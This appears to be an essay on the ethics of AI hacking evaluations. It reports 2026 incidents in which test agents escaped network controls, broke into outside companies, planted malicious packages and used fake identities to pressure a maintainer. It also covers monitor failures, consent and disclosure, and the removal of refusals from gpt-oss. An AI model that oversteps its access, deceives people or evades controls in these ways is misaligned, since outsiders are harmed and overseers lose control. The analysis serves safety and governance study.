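These percentages are useful for comparing models, but an evaluator should not put them directly into the calculation. The scenarios began after the permitted routes had failed, which probably made attacks on outsiders more likely than in a complete test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The low rates for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because these models more often suspected that the researchers were testing their alignment.

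The rate also depends on the scenario. In its own simulations, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 in a hacking task with no permitted solution. The two teams did not count exactly the same behaviour, but a rate of 1% in one set of scenarios and 30% in another is a reason to plan for a range of rates.

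In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks. This affects the estimate because correcting a faulty network connection removes one cause, but another model with the same tendencies may still reach outsiders through a different connection.

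#### One run can dominate the average

Anthropic's July figures show why the average number of outsiders per run can mislead. Of the six runs, four broke into the same company, one placed harmful code on 15 systems, and one scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a single company.

Across the six runs, models entered or ran code on 20 systems, or about three per run, counting each company as one system. Including scanned targets raises the average to about 1,500 per run, but no run was close to that average. Five runs reached 15 systems or fewer, and the sixth reached thousands.

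An evaluator can avoid this problem by estimating each path separately and recording the worst plausible case alongside the average. Separate estimates also distinguish scans from break-ins and make it easier to see which remedy would help. For example, limiting how many addresses an agent can contact would do little to protect the myNetwork maintainer, but it could have cut a scan of 9,000 targets to a few dozen.

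#### What a clean record can show

If no agent had gone out of scope in the institute's 122 runs, the result would have been reassuring, but it would not have shown that the chance of an agent doing so was close to zero.

If the true chance of an event per run is *p*, the probability of seeing no event in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the largest *p* that would still produce no events at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately 3/*n*, hence the name "rule of three". For 122 runs, the largest *p* is about 3/122, or 2.5%.

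Even with a clean record, the chance of a run reaching outsiders could therefore have been one in 40, and at that rate about three of the next 122 runs would reach them. Ruling out a chance above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs. The five models that stayed within scope in the real test had only 44 runs between them, so their average rate could still be nearly 7%.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the chance stays the same from run to run. The runs are not fully independent when agents can reuse one another's accounts, and a change of model, instructions or task can alter the chance. A clean record with last year's model is therefore weak evidence about this year's model.

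### Why the institute's rate and Anthropic's cannot be ranked

The institute's rate of 10 in 122 is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's July figure of 6 in 141,006 (about one in 23,500). This difference does not mean that the institute's testing was 2,000 times as dangerous, or that Anthropic was that much more careful.

The two organisations counted runs with different levels of internet access. Every run in the institute's test had open access. Anthropic's total covers runs in which a model could have obtained access, and Anthropic says that most of its hacking tests use environments with no internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that where a connection existed in its incidents, it was there by mistake, whereas the institute allowed access deliberately.

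They also counted different events. The institute included any action on the live internet beyond the scope of the test, such as opening a false account. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to somebody's systems. By Anthropic's standard, the institute's count would fall from 10 runs, perhaps to the one in which an agent briefly had access to the environment where a user was testing its code.

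The tasks and models also differed. The institute ran one kind of difficult challenge over a few days, mostly with two of the most capable models then available, while Anthropic reviewed many kinds of test and several generations of models. BTW Media says more generally that 141,006 is the size of a review and should not be used as the denominator of a failure rate.

Anthropic's later work supports this. Its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff examined them in August and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases of similar severity. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 because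 Anthropic had added transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely.

The incidents also arose under different institutional arrangements. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together several kinds of failure. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected their tests to the internet, and the institute did so intentionally. In Meta's case, a model exploited a flaw at another company. A single ranking would hide these differences, which matter more than the rates to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

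Anthropic's chance per run was much lower than the institute's, but six of its 141,006 runs still reached outsiders, not far below the institute's 10. A developer that runs tests on this scale cannot treat a chance of one in 23,500 per run as negligible.

### Keeping the map to a usable size

One objection is that a model with open internet access can contact almost anyone online, so a map of its reach would have to list the whole internet. Such a map would be useless, because listing "everyone" as a stakeholder would not help an evaluator prepare.

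Grouping outsiders by path deals with part of this problem. Five rows in the map above covered most of the outsiders in the institute's test, and the evaluator did not need to know their names. A row is specific enough if it helps someone choose a precaution. "Maintainers who receive code from strangers" is specific enough because the evaluator can stop the agent from submitting code, while "anyone on the internet" is too broad to suggest a precaution.

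The evaluator can also reduce the agents' reach. The institute allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It could have supplied common tools in advance, or allowed connections only to a list of download sites. A list is not always enough, since some sites, such as GitHub, both provide tools and accept contributions from strangers. For those sites, the evaluator needs controls that allow downloads but block account creation and uploads.

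The simulations provide some evidence that such obstacles work. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main cause, judging by the models' reasoning, was a practical barrier. In one case, Mythos 5 gave up on a route because the network blocked email and it could not get past GitHub's check for automated sign-ups. This finding also makes GPT-5.5's 0% rate less reassuring, because the model might attack more often if attacking became easier.

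Instructions were a weaker protection. The researchers returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work. With 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, the model continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. Models may give more weight to a user's instructions than to notes in a summary, so ordinary instructions might fail less often. The result is still a good reason to base the map on what the model can do.

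#### The institute's new rule on internet access

After the incident, UK AISI decided that staff must justify giving a model internet access, which had been the default in its hacking tests. Its other evaluations already had detailed network controls. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had tightened internet controls, introduced monitoring during runs and changed how it designs tests. The institute had paused its highest-risk hacking tests in the meantime and could now resume most of its evaluation work.

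Under the rule, the evaluator can use a map of reach to justify each path separately. The institute originally justified internet access on the grounds that a human attacker would have it. That is a good reason to let an agent read documentation and download tools, but a much weaker reason to let it write to strangers, unless the test is meant to measure deception. In that case, the evaluator could recruit people who agree to play the strangers.

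Restrictions that deny a model what a real attacker would have may cause a test to underestimate the danger after release, and the public would bear the consequences. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the institute's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much realism a particular measurement needs. An evaluator can settle that only by weighing what each path adds to the result against whom it exposes.

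Restrictions can also fail. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a move to offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. OpenAI used its models to attack the new barriers, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A map for an offline test can be much shorter, but it still needs rows for the outsiders a model could reach if a barrier failed.

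For those outsiders, monitoring can limit the damage by ending a run early. The timeline of the myNetwork attack that Willison reproduces covers more than 34 hours. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm only when it detected data leaving through Tor, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. With an earlier alarm, they might have stopped the runs before the agent contacted the maintainer. But the type of monitor matters. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

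## Consent, notice and repair for people who never agreed

Even with good monitoring, a hacking test may reach someone before the evaluator can stop it. The evaluator could not have asked for that person's consent beforehand, because nobody knew which people the model would target. Security researchers have long had a milder version of this problem. They start from informed consent, which *The Menlo Report* divides into notice, comprehension and voluntariness. In their companion to that report, Dittrich and colleagues explain that researchers have to work out who should consent, find a way to reach them, and explain technical risks to people who have only seen an application's screen.

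When researchers cannot get consent, they can ask an ethics board to waive the requirement, ask a platform to agree on its users' behalf, let people opt out, or tell them afterwards. They also have a duty to limit and repair any harm. The Menlo documents cover all of these except opt-out lists, which come from internet scanning.

### The "hypocrite commits" study

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get security flaws accepted into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Anyone can propose a change to the kernel by emailing a patch to the developers who maintain that part of it. The researchers looked for places where the code already met some of the conditions for a flaw. They wrote small patches that fixed a minor problem but also created the missing condition for a flaw, and called them "hypocrite commits".

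The researchers sent five patches from two false accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Three were flawed, one was an ordinary fix, and one was harmless because the attempt to plant a flaw had failed. If a maintainer approved a flawed patch, the researchers planned to point out the flaw and supply a correct version before the code entered the kernel. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported that none of the flawed code reached the main version of the kernel.

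The researchers did not consult their ethics board beforehand because they thought they were studying a review process, not people. They went to the board after readers of the paper's abstract raised concerns. The board ruled that the work was not human research and gave them an exemption letter. The ruling is defensible if the researchers learned only about the process, but they deceived identifiable people to do so. The Menlo working group proposed looking at a study's potential to harm people with this kind of case in mind.

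Kernel developers objected that the researchers had wasted their time and might have endangered the kernel's security, with little outside oversight, according to Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*. The dispute escalated in April 2021 over patches from a different project at the university, which was meant to find bugs in other people's patches automatically (Tom's Hardware, *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*). Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, believed the new patches were a continuation of the earlier experiment. He asked developers to stop accepting anything from the university and to review all its earlier contributions. Within days, the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board said that the recent patches seemed to have been sent in good faith.

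On 23 April, the foundation and its board asked the university to disclose all the flawed patches and withdraw the paper, and the researchers apologised the next day, according to the University of Minnesota's *Linux incident*. The researchers withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had accepted, and wrote that they should have worked with the kernel's developers before starting. The advisory board reported in May, and its recommendations, summarised in *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, included internal review of patches and a guide to best practices. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department apologised again for the extra work its "inappropriately designed" project had caused.

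Most of the harm came from the loss of trust rather than from the flawed patches, which did little damage. Maintainers had to carry out a large review, and honest contributors from the same university came under suspicion. The researchers could probably have avoided this by asking a few senior maintainers to agree to the experiment in advance, keep it secret from the reviewers, and make sure that no flawed patch was merged.

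The Mythos 5 agent that targeted myNetwork also used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept harmful code. The Minnesota researchers had chosen their target and planned to withdraw the patches, but UK AISI learned of the agent's attempt only after it had begun.

### Waiving consent

The Menlo working group lists four conditions for a waiver, which it takes from the US Common Rule:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
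- The waiver will not adversely affect their rights and welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably carry out the research without it.
- Where appropriate, subjects receive further information afterwards.

The Common Rule has since gained a fifth condition, which limits the use of information that identifies people. An ethics board decides whether a study meets the conditions. Dittrich and colleagues add that researchers must show that getting consent is impracticable, not just difficult or inconvenient. One of the working group's examples is a botnet of several hundred thousand home computers, whose owners nobody could find to inform.

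It is hard for a hacking test with open internet access to meet the first condition, because the evaluator cannot predict what will happen to each outsider. One may only be scanned, while another loses a customer database. A board cannot judge the risk to be minimal when either could happen to any of them.

The third condition is an even bigger obstacle. The Storm study needed real recipients, but a hacking test measures whether a model can break into a computer. The model can usually show this on a computer whose owner has agreed, and involving outsiders adds nothing to the result. When OpenAI's models went to Hugging Face for the answers, they made the test less informative as well as more harmful.

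The argument for waiving consent is stronger in some persuasion experiments, because people who know they are talking to a model may react differently. The group of people exposed is also easier to define. The Zurich researchers could have told an ethics board which forum they would use and what their accounts would claim to be. The board would still have had to decide whether invented identities and secret profiling posed only minimal risk.

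Even a valid waiver of informed consent would not authorise researchers to break into a computer system. *The Menlo Report* warns that researchers with a waiver may still face legal risk under privacy and trespass laws, which can require consent from the system's owner or the people communicating through it.

### Consent from a platform or network owner

*The Menlo Report* allows a network or platform owner to consent on its customers' behalf in some low-risk studies where asking every user is impractical. Whether the owner can do so depends largely on what users have already agreed to, for example in the terms of service. Permission for one purpose does not extend to another. In an example from Dittrich and colleagues, people who let researchers use their internet traffic to improve data delivery have not agreed to let it be used to increase the provider's revenue.

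The working group also notes that including only cooperative providers in a study may be unfair. Providers differ in how well they understand a request and how willing they are to help, so the study's burdens may fall on an unrepresentative group. But requiring every provider to agree could make useful research impossible.

The table applies this to capability evaluations and is original analysis.

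| Who gives consent | What they could agree to | What they could not agree to for others |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Test accounts and projects that are closed to ordinary users | Deceiving maintainers or putting malicious code in their projects |
| PyPI | Test packages in a closed copy of the registry | Running malware on the computers of people who use the public registry |
| A cloud company | Attacks on machines it has set aside for the test | Taking over a customer's application |
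| Senior maintainers of a software project | Flawed patches that they undertake to stop | Exposing the software's users to a patch they fail to stop |

In each row, the owner can accept risk to its own property and perhaps a small inconvenience to its users, but it has no authority to accept serious harm on their behalf. Terms of service would be a poor basis for such consent because they usually prohibit the conduct in question. According to UK AISI, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in the institute's test had violated its terms.

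Even when a platform's consent covers little, asking in advance gives the evaluator a contact who knows about the test and can quickly remove accounts or packages that a model leaves behind. This helps only with the platforms the evaluator thought to ask, and a model may use a small service with nobody on duty.

### Opt-out lists

Internet scanning comes closer than any other security research to involving everybody. A scanner sends a short message to a very large number of addresses and records which ones respond. Researchers cannot ask every owner first, so they offer to stop scanning the addresses of anyone who objects.

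Dittrich and colleagues describe guidelines from 1991 that advised researchers to alert service providers about their studies through mailing lists and bulletin boards, and to inform a national emergency response team so that network owners could tell research from an attack. They consider most of this impractical today because the internet has grown far beyond its research origins and the team no longer provides this service.

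The developers of ZMap, a widely used scanning tool, recommend that people who run scans coordinate with their hosting company and other network maintainers, check the law, offer an opt-out, and exclude anyone who asks, according to a summary by the security company Rapid7 (2013). Opting out takes more work with some scanning organisations than others. Microsoft tells people who want to opt out to block its scanning addresses in their own firewalls.

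Opting out often does not work. *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* reports that nearly 70% of the scanners it classed as survey scanners did not reveal who they were. Of those that did, about half had no effective way to opt out. Only seven checked that an opt-out request came from a legitimate administrator. *Researchers Scanning the Internet* (Ullrich, 2025), which tracked 36 groups that scan the internet, notes that people also disagree about which scans are ethical. Some object to any scan without permission, while others object only to scans that exploit a flaw or cause damage.

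An evaluator could adopt part of this practice by blocking a list of excluded addresses at the edge of the test network, where the block works even if the model ignores the list. This would stop direct connections but not those made through somebody else's computer, as OpenAI's models did. Few people would know to ask for exclusion. More fundamentally, an exclusion list treats silence as permission, which is reasonable for a scan because it does so little harm, but not for a break-in. For anything beyond a scan, the evaluator therefore needs a list of systems whose owners have agreed.

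Ullrich also recommends a technical standard for attributing internet probes, so that recipients can find out who is responsible. Evaluators could do the same by publishing the addresses their tests use and a contact who can stop a run. This might have helped Hugging Face, which dealt with an attack for days without knowing its source. But defenders could block traffic from those addresses, which would make a test less realistic.

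### Debriefing

When a board waives consent, it may require researchers to tell people afterwards that they were part of a study, and to let them have their data destroyed. If the study involved deception, the board may also require a debriefing to repair lost trust. *The Menlo Report* allows researchers to argue for an exception where learning about the deception would harm people more than the deception itself.

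To debrief people, researchers need a record of whom the study reached. After its July test, UK AISI searched all 122 runs with automated tools and expert review, then worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had contacted. This was possible because much of the activity took place on one platform, through accounts the institute could identify. Finding and notifying people is harder when a model uses other people's accounts, because part of the record is then on computers the evaluator does not control.

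Notice was incomplete in Anthropic's second incident, which involved a malicious package. Anthropic contacted the security firm and gave PyPI technical details of the attack, but its July account does not mention directly notifying the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. Anthropic may have had no way to identify them. A public notice with the package's name and the hour it was available would let the owners check for themselves.

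Debriefing can also correct false beliefs. The student who warned myNetwork's maintainer had begun to doubt his correct conclusion while arguing with fake users the agent had created. Telling him the users were invented would settle the matter for him, and posting a correction in the same discussion would settle it for other readers, but neither would make up for the time he spent arguing.

### When outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents

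The table compares when the outsiders were first exposed with when they were told.

| Test | First exposure | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | 9 July for other services; 11 July for Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the break-in itself; OpenAI had an alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; OpenAI was still notifying other services on 28 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
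| Anthropic's three incidents | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 27 July, but one of the three organisations could not be reached | 30 July |
| UK AISI's test | 25 July at the earliest | 28 July | Before publication; exact date not given | Exact date not given |

Anthropic notified the organisations within four days of starting its review, but the earliest exposure had happened about three months before. It was still trying to reach one of the three when it published. The other two had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out about them without the review. An evaluator therefore cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a test harmed nobody.

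Hugging Face detected its break-in but did not know who was behind it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its models had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

Notice to people further from the test had to pass through intermediaries. OpenAI said in its July update that it would notify the owners of the services whose accounts its models had entered, so account holders depended on those services to tell them. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI had not publicly named the services, so account holders could not have learned from the announcement whether they were affected. According to The Record, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the break-in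 had affected its partners' or customers' data.

Notice was quickest where a reporting channel already existed. OpenAI found on 5 July that its models had compromised Artifactory, and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. Software companies expect such reports and have staff to handle them.

### Limiting and repairing harm

The Menlo working group expects some harm to occur despite precautions. It advises researchers to prepare procedures and a notification list before they start, including for unlikely events with severe effects. If they cannot reach everyone, they should tell a service provider or another organisation that can act, though some will be less able or willing to do so. Dittrich and colleagues say researchers have a "special obligation" to inform people whose resources and welfare a study may harm.

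They also tell researchers to decide in advance when they would stop. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run in which models were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. After the software failed in early July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Models reached the internet again the next day. A rule to stop a test when such activity appears, and resume only once somebody has explained it, could have protected Hugging Face. Anthropic and UK AISI stopped their tests on the day they discovered a problem, but outsiders had already been exposed.

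A contact list is difficult to draw up when the model picks the targets, but the evaluator can prepare one for each path on the exposure map. The list for public code would include the security teams of the main hosting sites and registries. The list for break-ins could include national response teams, which can often find a system's owner. Anthropic's difficulty in reaching the third organisation suggests that evaluators should arrange such help beforehand.

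As repair, OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to a programme that provides defenders with its models' hacking abilities. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack to be released for others to study.

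Dittrich and colleagues ask whether there is a fair system for compensating people who bear a study's burdens. OpenAI's and Anthropic's July statements and UK AISI's incident report mention no payment to outsiders. Delangue could make his request publicly and in meetings with OpenAI's executives, but the maintainer of a small project has no such leverage. An evaluator could reduce this inequality by setting aside money before a test and offering to pay for investigation, repairs and lost time without waiting for a claim.

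### Who must be told by law

Two US state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most powerful models have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. Neither reporting duty requires the developer to tell the people or companies it has harmed, and California exempts the reports from its public records law.

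SB 53 does not exclude incidents that happen during testing, and a report must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. But most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have caused anything close to these harms.

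Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, but the exclusion might not apply here because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than such deception. OpenAI's models did get around its network controls, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires, or that the incident showed the necessary increase in risk.

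The duty also applies only to developers, so it does not cover a government institute or a contractor that tests somebody else's model. The Californian deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that discovers a break-in three months after it happens can still report it on time.

Data breach laws do more for the people affected. Every US state requires organisations to notify residents when certain kinds of personal information are exposed. But this duty generally falls on the organisation that owns the data, which after a hacking test would be the company the model broke into. That company can warn its customers only if it knows about the break-in.

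## Model weights: why the disclosure rules for software flaws do not carry over

Testing a model for dangerous abilities produces a finding about what the model can do and, often, a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Both can expose people to harm long after the test, even if the model never left its test environment. Security researchers have an established procedure for handling flaws they find in other people's software. OpenAI followed it in July 2026 when it told JFrog about the flaws its models had found in Artifactory and helped check the repairs. But the procedure offers little guidance on what to do with the models that found the flaws.

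### How researchers disclose a software flaw

Researchers call the procedure coordinated vulnerability disclosure. As *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines it, the public learns of a flaw only after the software's vendor has received a report and had enough time to fix it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from a centre that has long coordinated such disclosures, describes roughly these steps:

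1. A finder discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product.
2. The vendor checks the report and decides how urgent it is.
3. The vendor prepares a remedy, ideally a patch.
4. The finder, the vendor or both publish the flaw together with the remedy.
5. The people who run the software install the patch.

A coordinator can help if many vendors are involved or if the finder and the vendor disagree.

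The order matters because a public warning without a remedy can help attackers more than defenders. But the waiting period cannot last indefinitely, because a leak becomes more likely as time passes and more people learn of the flaw, and somebody else may discover it. If attackers are already using the flaw, CERT/CC advises speeding up disclosure.

### Where a dangerous capability differs

When an evaluator finds that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, there is often no separate vendor to warn, because the evaluator is the model's developer. Organisations sometimes play several roles in software disclosure too, but in this case there may be no outsider who knows about the problem or can press for a response.

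A contractor or government institute does have a developer to report to, but other developers' models may have the same ability. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not share reports with other affected organisations by default. The four surveyed forms run by AI developers each accept reports only about that developer's own systems. A finder therefore has to work out which other companies to tell.

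A dangerous capability may also be harder to patch than a software flaw. A programmer can usually repair a flaw without making the program less useful, but removing a dangerous capability may also remove knowledge that makes the model valuable. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of the ability to find unknown software flaws, which helps attackers break into critical infrastructure and helps defenders repair it. Refusal training and classifiers work somewhat like a patch while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but anyone with a copy of the weights can remove them.

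The people at risk cannot install a patch either. Someone who catches an engineered disease may never have used the model or heard of it. Other organisations may be able to protect them, for example if companies that make DNA to order improve their screening of customers' requests. Such measures can take much longer than a software update, and nobody can be sure when they are complete.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a procedure that allows for some of these differences. Finders would report a capability to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders" before the public was warned. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies and other organisations that can reduce the danger, such as DNA manufacturers.

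This fits better than ordinary disclosure because it does not assume that one vendor can solve the problem. But it works only if attackers do not know the capability is available or cannot get a model that has it. Publishing the weights gives attackers the model and makes secrecy hard to maintain, since anyone who downloads the model can test it and discover the capability.

### Who is exposed by the weights at each stage

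The table below is original analysis. It covers weights from test preparation to the model's possible release, and its last column records whether the evaluator could reverse the exposure.

| Stage | Who is exposed | How harm could reach them | Can the evaluator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a variant without refusals | The public; staff with access to the variant | Theft or misuse of a model that answers dangerous requests | Yes, if nobody has copied the variant |
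| Giving outside evaluators access | The public; the developer; the outside evaluators | More people and computers through which weights could leak | Partly, because ending access does not recover a hidden copy |
| Storing copies | The public; the developer | Theft of a copy that staff have forgotten or protected poorly | Yes, if staff find every copy before a thief does |
| Publishing results | People whom an attacker could harm; developers of similar models | Attackers learn which models are useful and how to alter them | No |
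| Releasing the weights | Anyone whom a user of the model could harm; companies that build on it; sites that host it | Users remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities | No |

Staff appear in the first row because criminals may try to bribe or threaten them, and because they would come under suspicion after a leak.

The danger a variant adds depends on how the evaluator made it. A skilled thief who steals the ordinary weights can remove the refusals fairly cheaply. A variant that the evaluator has also trained in biology or hacking is more valuable, because the evaluator has already supplied expertise and computing time that the thief would otherwise have to pay for. The evaluator therefore has good reason to guard such a variant more closely than the original model.

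UK AISI argues that outside auditors who can only send a model requests and read its answers cannot assess what someone could do by modifying it. Full access lets them estimate the worst case more rigorously, especially for a model whose weights the developer plans to release. If such a model leaks from an auditor, its weights get out earlier than planned and the developer loses the chance to cancel the release. If the developer meant to keep the model private, a leak creates a new exposure. To reduce that risk, auditors could fine-tune the private model (train it further) on the developer's computers without taking a copy.

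### How OpenAI withdrew its internal model

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI treated the weights of its internal research model as a hazard in their own right. It deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

OpenAI took several days to withdraw the models. According to its technical report, staff had reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving this family of models and locked the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model responsible for most of the break-in, and of models derived from it. On 29 July, staff shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that was still in light use. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

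OpenAI therefore needed nine days after linking its models to the break-in to shut down the last checkpoint it reports, even though every known copy was inside one company. An evaluator could shorten this delay by keeping a register of checkpoints, derived models and the people who can use them. A map that treats "the model" as a single object would leave out versions that are just as dangerous.

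Keeping encrypted weights instead of destroying them lets investigators run the model again to study what went wrong, but the weights could still be stolen. Restricting access to one model also does not protect outsiders permanently. In August, OpenAI predicted that other developers' models, including open ones, would soon reach comparable capabilities.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer cannot rely on withdrawing model weights after releasing them, so it has to estimate beforehand what other people could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, by testing the larger one.

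The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing the desired kind of answer.

They began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

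#### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it public, internal and artificial data. To make some of the artificial data, they used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into published laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.

One test used written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The version that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, the model scored above 20%, the researchers' approximate baseline for human experts. Testing only the release version would not have revealed this ability.

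The altered model did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than a version of o3 without refusals on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and lower on the others. It did about as well as o3, on average, on four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open model at the time, with a browser. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

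Wallace and colleagues also looked for signs that limiting the original training data had made gpt-oss safer. OpenAI had filtered out harmful biological material and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. Leaving out dangerous material made no clear difference in this case, though it may be the closest thing to a patch that survives release.

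#### Hacking

The hacking version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. It scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. None of the tested models completed any of the five cyber ranges without hints. The original had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not help.

Repeated attempts could partly make up for the model's lack of skill. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of a program, but doing so on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

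The researchers also gave the model a web browser. They blocked sites that contained solutions to prevent cheating, and they saw no cheating through the browser. Blocking those sites helped keep the results valid but would have done little to protect the owners of other websites. Browser access was less worrying with this model, which solved none of the cyber ranges, than it would be with the models of 2026.

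#### What OpenAI concluded from the test

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not greatly advance them. The results contributed to its decision to release the model. It did not release the altered versions, and it described the training only in general terms to give attackers less help.

The comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open models, because the researchers did not give those models the same additional training. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their datasets were small, their supporting software was simple, and they did not try restoring the biology texts that had been filtered out. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, although it consulted outside groups.

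The reasoning resembles the Storm researchers' defence that the same people would have received the spam anyway. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, another release exposes the public to little extra danger. But several releases that each add only a little risk can together take open models past a dangerous threshold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering the total risk as well as the increase from each release.

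### Open release in 2026

Worst-case testing has since become a common recommendation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls it a necessary step before releasing weights and advises developers to consider the whole range of altered models that could follow. Users can fine-tune a model, edit its weights directly, remove parts of it, merge it with another model or train a new model on its answers. Existing safeguards typically fail against this range of changes.

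CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recommends that developers test before release how well a model resists "abliteration", a method of removing refusals by changing the weights. It also recommends extending obligations to companies that run open models for customers, which makes sense because many people who use such a model never download it.

Developers do not have to follow all of these recommendations. CTC Sentinel objects that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no duty to publish the results. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, likewise finds no shared standard for deciding when to release weights. It reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models with their safeguards removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Removing safeguards is therefore routine, but these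 counts do not measure how often people use the altered models to cause harm.

Open models have also moved closer to the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By July 2025, Özcan and colleagues described open models as catching up in only a few months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) also reports that the gap has narrowed considerably. On one 2025 test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the best open and closed models both scored within five percentage points of the estimated level of human experts.

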